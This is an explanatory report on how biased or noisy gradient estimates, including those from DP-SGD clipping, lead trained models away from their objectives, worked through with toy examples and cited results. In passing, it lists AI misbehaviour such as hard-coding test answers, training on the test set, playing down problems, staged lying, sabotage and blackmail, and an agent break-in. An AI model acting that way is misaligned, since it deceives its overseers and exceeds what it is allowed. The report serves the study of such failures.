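# Gradient misspecification and underfitting from gradient variance as sources of misaligned behaviour

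## What do gradient misspecification and underfitting mean?

Gradient misspecification and underfitting are two ways in which training can leave a machine learning model with behaviour that its developers did not intend. Developers choose a quantity to optimise, such as the average reward that a model earns for its answers. A training algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, in many small steps. Each step should improve the chosen quantity, but in practice the algorithm can only estimate which direction does so. Gradient misspecification occurs when the estimates are wrong on average, so training steers the model towards something else. Underfitting occurs when the model does not fully learn the task. This may happen when the estimates are right on average but vary widely, though underfitting also has other causes.

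The mathematics of both errors is decades old. Alec Harris first used the two terms to name causes of AI misalignment in *A misalignment taxonomy*, a short post published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 21 June 2026.

CeSIA's textbook chapter *Misalignment Risks* defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what we want and keep doing so as they become more capable. Misaligned behaviour falls short of that, though not always dramatically. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists models that hard-code the answers to test cases, train on the test set or play down problems in order to score well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy, oversold work, based largely on its author's own use of the models on tasks that are hard to check, where such faults are likely to be more common. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for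 Beginners* mentions more alarming behaviour, including lying, sabotage and blackmail, but notes that many of these cases come from experiments that researchers staged on purpose. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* uses "behavioral alignment" for what a model does, and leaves open whether any deeper motive lies behind it. This report uses "behaviour" in the same sense when discussing both gradient misspecification and underfitting from gradient variance.

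### One question and two replies

Suppose a help-desk model faces a single question, from a customer asking where a parcel is. It can look the order up or guess. The developers award 10 points for a look-up and 8 for a guess, since guesses are quick and often right. One parameter, θ, sets the probability of a look-up, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the two replies are equally likely, and p approaches 1 as θ grows. A rule like this, which gives each possible reply a probability, is called a policy.

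The objective is the expected reward, J = 10p + 8(1 − p). *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the objective for a language model in the same way, as the reward averaged over prompts and over the model's responses to them. The gradient is the slope of the objective, that is, how fast J changes as the parameters change. Here it equals 2p(1 − p), or +0.5 at the start, so θ should rise. Gradient descent takes a small step in the improving direction, finds the slope again and repeats, and a number called the learning rate sets the length of the step. (The word "descent" suits a loss, which should go down. With a reward the same procedure goes up.)

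Nobody can compute the exact slope at every step when training a real model. When a language model learns to predict the next word, its loss is an average over the whole training text, and processing all of that text for each step would take far too much computation. The algorithm therefore computes the gradient on a small random sample, called a minibatch. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards for them, is harder still because the reward is only a number, with no slope to trace back to the parameters. The usual solution is the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. It samples a response and multiplies its reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the response's probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "reward-weighted maximum likelihood", meaning that training makes each sampled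 response more likely in proportion to its reward.

At even odds, a sampled look-up gives the help-desk model an estimate of 10 × 0.5 = +5. A sampled guess gives 8 × (−0.5) = −4, since 8 points is also a positive reward and pushes towards more guessing. The average of the two is +0.5, which is the true gradient. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the true gradient, so here it is zero. Variance measures how far single estimates scatter around their own average, and here it is high, since each estimate lies 4.5 away from an average of 0.5. The average over a minibatch of 20 replies has the wrong sign whenever eight or fewer are look-ups, which happens about a quarter of the time. With 100 replies, the sign is still wrong about one time in seven. The chapter on REINFORCE in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats estimating the gradient with low variance as the central difficulty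 of the approach, even though the gradient itself is easy to write down.

The standard remedy is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before the update. With a baseline of 9, a look-up counts as +1 and a guess as −1, and the estimates become 1 × 0.5 and (−1) × (−0.5). Both are now +0.5, so the estimates no longer vary. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than expected. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves in one line that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average estimate. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero, and multiplying them all by a constant baseline still gives zero. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on which response the model sampled. For batches of many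 samples, *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states the condition that each sample's baseline must be independent of its own reward.

The expected reward is a good rule of thumb for the baseline, but it does not always minimise variance, although *Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes it as the choice that does. It minimises variance in the example when the odds are even. Once the model looks orders up nine times in ten, the expected reward is 9.8, while the baseline that removes all variance is 8.2.

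Bias can creep in without anybody touching the reward. Some training pipelines generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same response. Exaggerate the difference for clarity: the generating software looks orders up 40% of the time, while the gradient code works as if the figure were 50%. Without a baseline the average estimate is now 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, and the sign has flipped. If the same distortion of the odds persists, the average update favours guessing at every value of p, and training ends with a model that always guesses, although a look-up still earns 10 points and a guess 8. (The baseline of 9 would happen to cancel this error at the starting point, because both samples then give +0.5. That is a piece of luck in an example with two replies and even odds.)

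*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias that such a mismatch can cause. The bound is twice the product of the largest advantage, the largest gradient of a log-probability and the average distance between the two sets of probabilities. For the help-desk model without a baseline, the bound is 1.0 and the actual bias is 0.9.

A less obvious case of gradient misspecification can arise when developers add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another and depends on their order. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that a gradient formula intended to reduce variance is misspecified, because it estimates the gradient of the divergence with the two distributions swapped.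 In the paper's experiments, training with this formula led to a different policy from the one that maximises the stated objective, and larger samples did not fix the problem.

### The two labels

*A misalignment taxonomy* classifies failures by why a model becomes misaligned, not by what sort of agent results. It lists five "inner" reasons, including gradient misalignment, and two "outer" ones. Gradient misalignment occurs when the gradient, or another method used to fit the model to the objective, is so biased that the model instead becomes aligned with "whatever the gradient is effectively pointing toward". A footnote offers "gradient misspecification" as an alternative name. The post's only example is that current reinforcement learning methods produce agents that approximately follow causal decision theory. The gradient would be misspecified if another decision theory served the objective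 better.

Underfit misalignment occurs when, "for prosaic reasons", the model does not behave as the objective demands even on the training distribution, the kinds of situations it met in training. Laboratories could in principle see such failures before release, but Alec Harris suggests that the failures might be too subtle to catch, or that laboratories might be too careless to check. He proposes a larger model and longer training as remedies.

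In the remaining kinds of inner misalignment, the model protects a partly formed goal from further training, learns a proxy that matched the objective perfectly throughout training, or keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions while its goals break down. In the outer kinds, capability training overrides alignment training, or the rewards don't capture what the developers intended.

The post mentions variance only in a second footnote, a single sentence attached to the word "bias", where the author says he would call issues from variance in the gradient "underfit misalignment". The post offers no mathematics or experiment to support this, and classing variance problems as underfitting fits the rest of the definition only loosely. With a perfect, noise-free gradient and a learning rate of 0.1, the help-desk model needs about 66 steps to reach a 90% rate of look-ups and about 540 to reach 99%.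 If the developers stop after 66 steps, the model still guesses one time in ten, which is underfitting caused by short training rather than variance.

A model can also be too small. Suppose a second customer asks for the shop's opening hours, a question the model does best to answer from memory. With only one parameter, it must use the same probability of a look-up for both questions, however long it is trained. A second parameter would let it learn a different probability for each.

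Alec Harris's two remedies, a larger model and longer training, address these two causes. The direct remedies for gradient variance are larger minibatches and better baselines, which the post does not mention. A larger model has no obvious effect on variance, and whether longer training averages it out depends on the step size. It therefore seems safer to treat variance as one of several possible causes of underfitting, since a half-learned objective does not prove that the gradient was noisy.

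### Inner or outer?

The terms "inner" and "outer" are older than the post, and people use them in more than one way. *Outer vs inner misalignment* describes the outer problem as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, and the inner problem as ensuring that a policy trained on this reward actually tries to act on those preferences. It acknowledges that the distinction is hard to pin down. Alec Harris calls a failure outer if the objective developers write down departs from their intention, and inner if the trained model departs from that objective. (He uses "human misalignment" for the separate matter of whether the intention was good.) By his definition, a biased gradient is an inner failure, because the objective may match the developers' intention perfectly.

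A commenter objected that gradient misalignment is "definitely a type of outer misalignment". Alec Harris granted that the classification is not obvious, but he did not change his. He replied that if a biased gradient counts as a mistake in specification, then any inner failure could also count as outer misalignment, since one can always say that the developers failed to specify the right training regimen.

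The two may have been closer than this suggests. The same commenter proposed a further inner kind, "optimization failure", in which the examples and the reward are good but gradient descent itself introduces a strong misaligned bias. This nearly matches the post's description of gradient misalignment. Yet Alec Harris put it under the perfect stand-in, reasoning that such a bias would in practice lead the model to some correlate of the goal. The category does not seem settled, since two people gave almost the same failure different names.

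*On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyses REINFORCE with rewards that contain an error. The resulting estimate is a correct gradient for the erroneous reward but, in general, a biased one for the true reward. Whether an update is biased therefore depends on the objective it is measured against. The commenter could use this to argue that a biased gradient is the exact gradient of some other, unintended objective. That reinterpretation always works with a single parameter, and the help-desk model's mismatched updates look just like training on a reward that favours guesses. It can fail with many parameters, because the update directions may not be the gradient of any function. No unintended objective explains the updates in such cases, so they seem to me to merit their own category.

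In practice, the classification affects where a developer looks for the fault. With the two mismatched pieces of software, a developer reviewing the rewards would find 10 and 8, as intended. Raising the reward for a look-up above 12 would reverse the model's behaviour, but the cause would still be there when the software or task next changed. For such disputes, Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, sensibly advises deciding beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. If the training process is responsible for following the objective's gradient, a biased estimator is a failure of the training process.

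*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* challenges an assumption behind this scheme. It argues that a loss function need not directly express what the developers want, because its purpose is to shape the network. On that view, a difference between the update and the gradient is not a fault in itself, and a biased estimator could be harmless or even helpful. This is a reason not to count every bias as misalignment, but it is not a reason to ignore bias when a model's behaviour departs from an objective that its developers did intend.

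### Two neighbouring failures

Reward misspecification is an error in the objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it in terms of the gap between the proxy reward used in training and the true reward, which developers cannot access directly. Suppose the help-desk team takes its points from customer ratings, and customers give a confident guess 11 points when it deserves 8. The exact gradient at the start is then 0.25 × (10 − 11) = −0.25, and flawless training produces a model that always guesses. The mismatched software produced the same behaviour with the right rewards, so developers cannot identify the cause from the behaviour alone.

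Much of the discussion of misbehaving language models concerns the training objective. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* links imitation of human text to human vices, human approval to flattery, automatic checkers to ruthless literalism, and approval from another language model to trickery. Its example of ruthless literalism is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. In all four cases, the incentive comes from what training imitates or rewards, so an exact, noiseless gradient would not remove it.

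Other failures appear only once a model leaves its training distribution. A LessWrong reference page, *Inner alignment*, describes how correlations in the training data can make a model appear to pursue the objective until deployment breaks the correlation. Suppose every customer in training quoted an order number, and a help-desk model learned to look up orders whenever it saw one. It would score perfectly in training, but guess when a customer in deployment had mislaid the number. This can happen without a biased gradient or an unfinished training run, and a test on the training distribution would find nothing wrong. Such a test would, by definition, reveal underfit misalignment, and it would also reveal a gradient bias that had pulled the model away from the objective, if the test measured the objective itself.

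### An earlier attempt to define alignment for gradient descent

Six years before the taxonomy, Edouard Harris (2020), in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, applied alignment terms to the training algorithm itself. He treated gradient descent as the optimiser and the loss L as the "base objective" that its human designer assigns to it. Because gradient descent stops when every component of the gradient is zero, he inferred that its "true objective" is to minimise G, the sum of the sizes of those components. He defined an optimiser's capability as the average change in its objective over an endless training run, measured from the start. He defined alignment as the accumulated change in L divided by the accumulated change in G. This ratio measures how far progress towards the algorithm's supposed objective also brings progress towards the designer's.

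Edouard Harris illustrated this with three optimisers. The first reaches the lowest point of the loss. The second starts elsewhere and stops in a shallower dip, where the gradient is also zero, and Harris counts it as equally capable but less aligned. The third never shortens its steps, so it circles the lowest point without settling, and he calls its performance capability-limited. Harris assumes that every batch contains the entire dataset, so the algorithm always has the exact gradient, with neither bias nor variance. The second optimiser is therefore not an example of gradient misspecification, and the third is not an example of underfitting from noise. They show that a correct gradient can also lead to a poor result.

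Edouard Harris wrote in the comments that the form of the "true objective" "is in fact wrong", as another commenter had hinted, and that he was working on a correction. The help-desk model shows one problem with it. If the model starts with a 5% look-up rate, the gradient is about 0.1. As training improves the model, the gradient grows to 0.5 at a 50% look-up rate and only then shrinks. An algorithm that minimised the size of the gradient would instead have moved the model towards constant guessing, where the gradient also vanishes. Harris also accepted the objection that the "true objective" is not unique, which leaves the alignment ratio without a unique value. He later said that he disagreed with around 20% of the post, though he still thought it a decent first attempt. Bias and variance don't require a guess at what the algorithm is "really" optimising, because both compare the estimate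 with the gradient of an objective that the developers have named.

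## Which of these errors does more training remove?

Longer training reliably removes only the error a model starts with, which is the distance between its first parameters and the point its updates lead to. The effect of noise shrinks only if the learning rate shrinks too, and a constant bias remains however long training lasts. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) includes all three in one inequality for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), meaning gradient descent on minibatches.

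### The bound

Ajalloeian and Stich treat each estimate as the sum of the true gradient, a bias and noise that averages zero. The objective here is a loss. After T steps,

F_T ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))^T F_0 + ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + γLσ²/(2μ(1 − m)).

F_0 is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, F_T is the expected gap after T steps, and γ is the learning rate. The other symbols describe the loss and the errors:

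- L limits how fast the gradient can change between nearby points.
- μ sets a minimum steepness. Wherever the loss lies above its lowest value, the squared length of the gradient must be at least 2μ times the difference. This rules out plateaus and shallow dips where training could get stuck.
- m and ζ² limit the bias, whose squared length may not exceed m times the squared gradient plus ζ². So m (which must be below 1) covers bias that fades as the gradient fades, and ζ² covers bias that remains when the gradient has gone.
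- σ² is the variance of the noise that remains however small the gradient becomes. A further constant, M, allows for noise that grows with the gradient, and affects only how large γ may be.

The starting error shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, so it approaches zero with more training. The bias term contains neither the number of steps T nor the step size γ, so neither longer training nor smaller steps reduce it. The noise term is proportional to γ, so smaller steps reduce it.

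The proof shows why the learning rate γ affects bias and noise differently. In one step, the expected loss falls by at least γ(1 − m)/2 times the squared gradient norm, minus γζ²/2 for the bias and γ²Lσ²/2 for the noise. Halving the learning rate halves both the progress term and the bias term, so their ratio stays the same, but it quarters the noise term.

Ajalloeian and Stich checked this on a ten-parameter quadratic loss, chosen because it is hard to optimise. They fixed the learning rate at 0.01, added a constant bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, and ran each case without noise and with noise of variance 1. Without noise, even the small bias raised the level at which the loss stopped falling. With noise, the small bias hardly mattered because the noise already kept the loss above that level, but the large bias still determined where the loss stopped. Noise in a training run can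 therefore hide the effect of a small bias, which should show when the learning rate drops. The agreement with the bound is not very surprising, because the problem satisfies all of the bound's assumptions.

Practitioners usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which reduces the error from noise but not the error from bias. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) gives an example with a single parameter that starts exactly at the optimum. There is no noise, the learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2), and every gradient has a constant bias ε. The parameter still moves away from the optimum towards −ε, covering half the distance in the first step and nine tenths of it within nine steps.

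The same happens when a model trains on incomplete data and the method used to fill in missing values biases the gradient. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) proves that, even with a shrinking learning rate, the guaranteed accuracy stops improving at a level set by the squared bias. It proposes correcting the bias instead. Optimisers that adjust the learning rate separately for each parameter don't avoid the problem either. In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), the guarantees for two popular ones, Adagrad and RMSProp, also contain a bias term.

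### Two behaviours, one common and one rare

Suppose the help-desk model has to learn two habits, each with its own parameter θ. One is to look up the order when a customer asks about a parcel. The other is to check a customer's identity before changing a delivery address, and the model needs this habit a thousand times less often. At θ = 0 the model hasn't learned the habit at all, at θ = 1 it has learned it completely, and below 0 it is further from the habit than when it started.

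The loss for each habit is a(θ − 1)²/2, so the gradient is a(θ − 1). The strength of the training signal, a, is 1 for the common habit and 0.001 for the rare one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact gradients, each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance for the common habit and a ten-thousandth for the rare one. After 1,000 steps, the model has learned the common habit but moved only about 9.5% of the way to the rare one. After 50,000 steps, it has moved about 99.3% of the way. Longer training removes this simplest form of underfitting, as *A misalignment taxonomy* suggests.

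If both gradients also have a constant bias of 0.002, training stops moving a parameter when a(θ − 1) + 0.002 = 0, or θ = 1 − 0.002/a. The common habit settles at 0.998, a negligible error, but the rare one heads for −1. Its true gradient at the start is −0.001, so the bias is twice as large and reverses the sign. Longer training now makes the rare habit worse, taking it from −0.095 after 1,000 steps to −0.993 after 50,000.

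The bound predicts these end points exactly. With m and σ² at zero, it allows a remaining loss of ζ²/(2μ). This is 0.000002 for the common habit and 0.002 for the rare one, which match the losses at 0.998 and −1. The loss on the rare habit has quadrupled since the start of training, but the total loss has fallen by 99.6% because the common habit accounted for nearly all of the initial loss. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) derives an exact recursion of the same form for another quadratic problem, where the influence of the starting point shrinks geometrically but the average still converges to the wrong answer.

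A bias can do damage even when it is smaller than the signal. For example, a habit with a = 0.004 would stop halfway, at 0.5. If the bias had the opposite sign, the rare habit would overshoot to 3 instead of going backwards.

If the gradient has random noise instead of the bias, with standard deviation 0.1 and drawn afresh at every step, the average path is the same as with exact gradients, but individual training runs scatter around it. After 1,000 steps, the rare habit averages 0.095 across runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. If the noise is normally distributed, about 38% of runs end with the habit below 0, which is worse than before training.

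Longer training at the same learning rate raises the average to 0.993 after 50,000 steps, but the scatter also grows to 0.71, and about 8% of runs still end below 0. Training for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the average as far as 1,000 steps at 0.1, and cuts the scatter from 0.30 to about 0.095. Averaging ten samples at each of the 1,000 steps would do the same with the same total number of samples. Longer training therefore reduces the scatter if the steps are made smaller, but a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many steps.

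| Gradient | Learning rate | Steps | Common habit | Rare habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| Exact | 0.1 | 50,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Bias of 0.002 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.998 | −0.095 |
| Bias of 0.002 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.998 | −0.993 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.000 ± 0.023 | 0.095 ± 0.30 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 1.000 ± 0.023 | 0.993 ± 0.71 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.000 ± 0.007 | 0.095 ± 0.095 |
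| Noise of 0.1 | 0.01 | 500,000 | 1.000 ± 0.007 | 0.993 ± 0.22 |

Both errors are largest for the behaviour with the weak training signal. A bias b displaces the end point by b/a, so making the signal a thousand times weaker makes the displacement a thousand times larger. The long-run scatter from noise is roughly the square root of γσ²/(2a), so the same weakening multiplies it by about 30. This matters for alignment because some of the behaviour researchers most want from a model, such as how it acts in an emergency, may seldom come up in training.

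### Biases that training can overcome

Some biases leave no lasting error. If ζ² is zero, the bias fades along with the gradient, and Ajalloeian and Stich show that SGD can still reach the optimum, but more slowly. Their main example is a way to save bandwidth when many computers train one model together. Each computer sends only the largest components of its gradient and drops the rest. For the help-desk model, keeping only the larger of the two components would mean training only the common habit for the first 66 steps. Training would then start on the rare habit, because its gradient would now be the larger one.

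They also tried the trick on ResNet18, a neural network that classifies images, and kept only 1% of the components at each step. The network reached about the same training error as with ordinary SGD, but took longer. Their theory doesn't strictly cover this run, because it used momentum, which blends each update with earlier ones.

Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2025), in *Descent with Misaligned Gradients and Applications to Hidden Convexity*, recover the optimum even when the bias does not fade. "Misaligned" here refers to the angle between two vectors, not to AI alignment. They assume that at every point the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient is below a fixed limit smaller than 90 degrees, and that the average estimate is at least a fixed fraction of the gradient's length. With a single parameter, the angle condition means that the average estimate has the right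 sign. An estimator that always returned +1 or −1 with the correct sign would be badly biased near the optimum, where the true gradient is almost zero, but descent with shrinking steps would still converge to the optimum.

The result also requires the loss to be convex, so that it has no separate dips to get stuck in, and its gradient to change smoothly. Repeated gradient estimates must be independent, none may exceed a fixed length, and the algorithm must be given a rough limit on how far away the optimum could be. The guarantee applies to an algorithm by Bhaskara and colleagues, not to plain SGD. This algorithm averages larger and larger minibatches, rescales each average to length one, and applies a correction whenever the parameters stray too far. The guaranteed error falls with the cube root of the number of estimates, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many estimates.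 If the bias comes from a matrix that multiplies the gradient and changes only slowly, a second algorithm, closely related to SGD with momentum, needs about a hundred times as many for the same reduction.

The constant bias of 0.002 violates the angle condition, but a check at the start of training would miss it. At that point, the true gradient for the two habits is (−1, −0.001) and the average estimate is (−0.998, +0.001). The angle between them is only about a tenth of a degree, although the rare habit is already moving the wrong way. Once the model has learned the common habit, that component of the gradient is almost zero and the angle exceeds 90 degrees. Requiring the condition to hold at every point is therefore demanding, and the condition is hardest to meet late in training, when only the weak signals remain.

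A bias can also disappear because the estimator itself improves. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) analyses estimators whose bias decays on average because they accumulate data as they run. More training helps because it adds data, but it would not help if the estimator discarded old samples.

In *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) complain that each new paper on biased SGD relies on its own assumptions. They map how these assumptions relate and give examples in which a biased estimator outperforms an unbiased one. So knowing that a gradient is biased is not enough to predict whether more training will remove the resulting error.

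### Accepting bias to reduce noise

Developers sometimes accept a bias on purpose to reduce variance. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can learn human preferences from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Ideally the loss would account for every line of reasoning that could lead to each answer, but there are far too many, so the usual method samples one, which makes the gradient noisy. Zhu and colleagues mix this gradient with one computed with the reasoning switched off, which is less noisy but may be more biased because it ignores the reasoning. An even mix cuts the variance from sampled reasoning to a quarter.

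Zhu and colleagues choose the ideal mix by minimising the squared bias plus the variance. In their convergence bound, however, the remaining error is the squared bias plus γL times the variance, as in Ajalloeian and Stich's. The two expressions match only when γL = 1, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If the learning rate γ is a tenth of 1/L, the variance counts only a tenth as much in the bound, so minimising the plain sum accepts more bias than minimising the bound would. The longer a developer can train with small steps, the weaker the case for accepting bias to reduce variance.

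A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the mixture had a win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, against 18.3% with the standard preference method. This doesn't show that lower variance caused the improvement, because the mixture also trains on a second set of answers, which the model produced without reasoning.

### What the example leaves out

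The loss in the two-habit example has a single optimum, but a neural network's loss does not. For general smooth losses, Ajalloeian and Stich can only show that the gradient becomes small on average, down to a level set by the bias. This does not ensure that the model learns the rare habit, because that habit's gradient at θ = 0 is 0.001, already below the bias of 0.002, so the guarantee holds before training begins. They also give a convex loss with a constant slope far from the optimum, where a large enough bias drives the parameter away forever at any learning rate. When the loss has several dips, errors early in training may determine which one the model ends up in, and accurate gradients later may not undo this. Noise can help SGD escape from poor dips.

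Real behaviours also share parameters. If both habits depended on the same θ and required the same value, the rare one would be learned as fast as the common one. If the rare habit required θ = −1 instead, exact training would settle at θ = 0.998 and almost entirely fail to produce the rare habit, even without bias or noise. As with the question about opening hours, fixing this would require a second parameter rather than more training steps.

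The noise in the example has the same size everywhere. In real training, the noise usually depends on the parameters, so it can bias training towards some solutions instead of averaging out.

The example also gives both habits the same bias and noise, and the unequal harm depends on this. If each habit's bias came only from conversations about that habit, the rare habit's bias would be a thousand times smaller, and the habit would settle at 0.998 like the common one. Noise that came only from those conversations would leave both habits with about the same long-run scatter. A weak signal is a particular disadvantage when the error comes from a source outside those conversations, such as a faulty formula that shifts every gradient by the same amount, or noise that developers add to every parameter to protect the privacy of the training data.

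## Can a biased gradient harm some groups and spare others?

Yes, and the clearest examples come from training that protects privacy. Developers who train on medical records may want a guarantee that nobody can tell from the finished model whether a particular record was in the data. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn: adding or removing one example may change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual algorithm for neural networks, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), achieves this by biasing the gradient in one step and adding noise to it in the next:

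ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖)

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (γ/|B|) · (Σ ḡ_i + N(0, σ²C²I))

Here g_i is the gradient of a single example, |B| is the number of examples in the minibatch and γ is the learning rate. The first line is norm clipping, which limits the influence of any one example by shortening any gradient longer than C to length C. This is different from the ratio clipping used in reinforcement learning. The second line adds Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC for each parameter, to mask the influence that remains.

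### How clipping turns a gradient

Suppose a minibatch for the help-desk model holds two examples. The model already handles the parcel question fairly well, so that example's gradient is only (1, 0). It still gets the address change badly wrong, so that gradient is (0, 7). The average is (0.5, 3.5), mostly a correction for address changes. Clipping at C = 1 shrinks the second gradient to (0, 1), and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5), which is five times shorter and points 37 degrees away from the original. A learning rate five times higher would restore the length but not the direction.

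Each habit has its own parameter here, so the turn only delays the learning of address changes. When examples share a parameter but have different best values for it, clipping can do damage that more training would not undo. Suppose θ = 0 is best for nine customers and θ = 10 is best for a tenth, and each customer's loss is half the squared distance from their best value. Exact gradient descent settles at the mean, θ = 1. Clipping with C = 1 limits the tenth customer's gradient to a magnitude of 1, so training settles at θ = 0.11, where the other nine gradients balance it. Compared with exact gradient descent, clipping lowers the loss for each of the nine from 0.5 to 0.006 and raises the loss for the tenth from 40.5 to 48.9.

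### The rare digit

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this kind of unequal harm in classifiers of faces, tweets and wildlife photographs. To look for the cause, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of 8s. Either clipping or noise alone reduced this to 93%. Using both reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 2, which was still common, fell only from 99% to 98%.

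Clipping and noise therefore do far more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that noise alone does little harm because the rare digit's gradients are large enough to overcome it. Clipping removes that advantage. Training for more epochs (passes through the data) did not close the gap.

A biased gradient can even benefit some groups. Private training made a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts less accurate for users with moderately large vocabularies but more accurate for those with very small ones, because the model favoured the most popular words.

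### Shorter steps or turned steps?

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tried to establish which part of DP-SGD causes the harm. They use "gradient misalignment" to mean the angle between a minibatch's average gradient before clipping and after it. The term means something different in *A misalignment taxonomy*, where it names a type of failure. The angle also differs from bias, since random noise changes the direction of individual gradients without biasing their average, and shortening every gradient by the same factor biases the average but leaves its direction unchanged.

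Their measure of harm is a group's excess risk, meaning its expected loss under the private model minus its loss at the best non-private parameters. Building on an expansion by Tran and colleagues, they approximate what one training step adds to it. To leading order, the three parts are:

- Magnitude: γ⟨g_a, E[g_B − s·g_B]⟩
- Direction: γ⟨g_a, E[s·g_B − ḡ_B]⟩
- Noise: (γ²/2) · Tr(H_a) · C²σ²

The group's average gradient is g_a, the minibatch's average gradient is g_B before clipping and ḡ_B after it, and s is the ratio of their lengths. E averages over minibatches, and angle brackets denote the dot product. Tr(H_a) adds up the curvature of the group's loss over all parameters, that is, how fast its slope changes. (If the noise is divided by the size of the minibatch, as in the update above, the noise term needs a further factor of 1/|B|².)

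For the address change in the two-example minibatch, the magnitude part is 19.6γ and the direction part is 1.4γ. For the parcel question they are 0.4γ and −0.4γ, so the turn exactly makes up for the shorter step. In this step, shortening the gradient harms the address change much more than turning it does. Esipova and colleagues argue that turning matters more over a whole training run, because a higher learning rate can make up for short steps but can't correct their direction. They acknowledge that the parts for single steps cannot be added up to explain the final model. The split is also not unique, since one could turn the gradient first and then shorten it.

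They therefore compared whole training runs, without noise, on a set of digits in which only about 1% were 8s. One network took steps in the true direction but with the clipped length, and recognised 93.5% of 8s. Another took steps in the clipped direction with the original length, and recognised 84.1%. The networks recognised 99.0% and 96.8% of 2s, respectively. These results support the argument, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of direction because the networks also took steps of different lengths.

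Esipova and colleagues preserve the average gradient's direction by scaling gradients by the same factor. They choose a bound Z that few gradients exceed in length, and multiply every gradient within the bound by C/Z. With Z = 7, the two help-desk gradients become (0.14, 0) and (0, 1), and their average points the same way as before. An earlier version of the method, by Bu and colleagues, discarded any gradient longer than Z. Esipova and colleagues instead clip such gradients to length C, and adjust Z during training using a noisy count of the gradients that are too long. Neither version requires group labels.

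The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few people wear glasses. The task was to classify each person as male or female.

| Training | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
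| Scaling, long gradients discarded | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Scaling, long gradients clipped | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

Ordinary DP-SGD cost the rare digit about 58 percentage points and the common one 9. With the repair, the costs fell to about 19 and 6. For faces with glasses the cost fell from 15.7 points to 5.2, and for faces without them from 9.3 to 1.6. (The 84.3% without privacy is lower than the 93.5% in the noise-free test, so figures from the two experiments should not be compared directly.)

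A group can lose more accuracy than others even if it isn't rare. On census data with equal numbers of men and women, DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of income predictions by 10.6 points for men and 3.6 for women.

The improvement on the rare digit may not be due entirely to the gradient's direction. Esipova and colleagues ran DP-SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and the repaired method with 0.1. Scaling needs a higher rate because it shrinks the gradients, but ordinary DP-SGD might have done better with a higher rate too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had reached 77% on a similarly rare 8 using ordinary DP-SGD with the same clipping limit, noise setting, minibatch size and number of epochs, but with a learning rate of 0.05 and a different network. The 26.3% for ordinary DP-SGD may therefore be partly due to slow training.

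### Does the noise cancel out?

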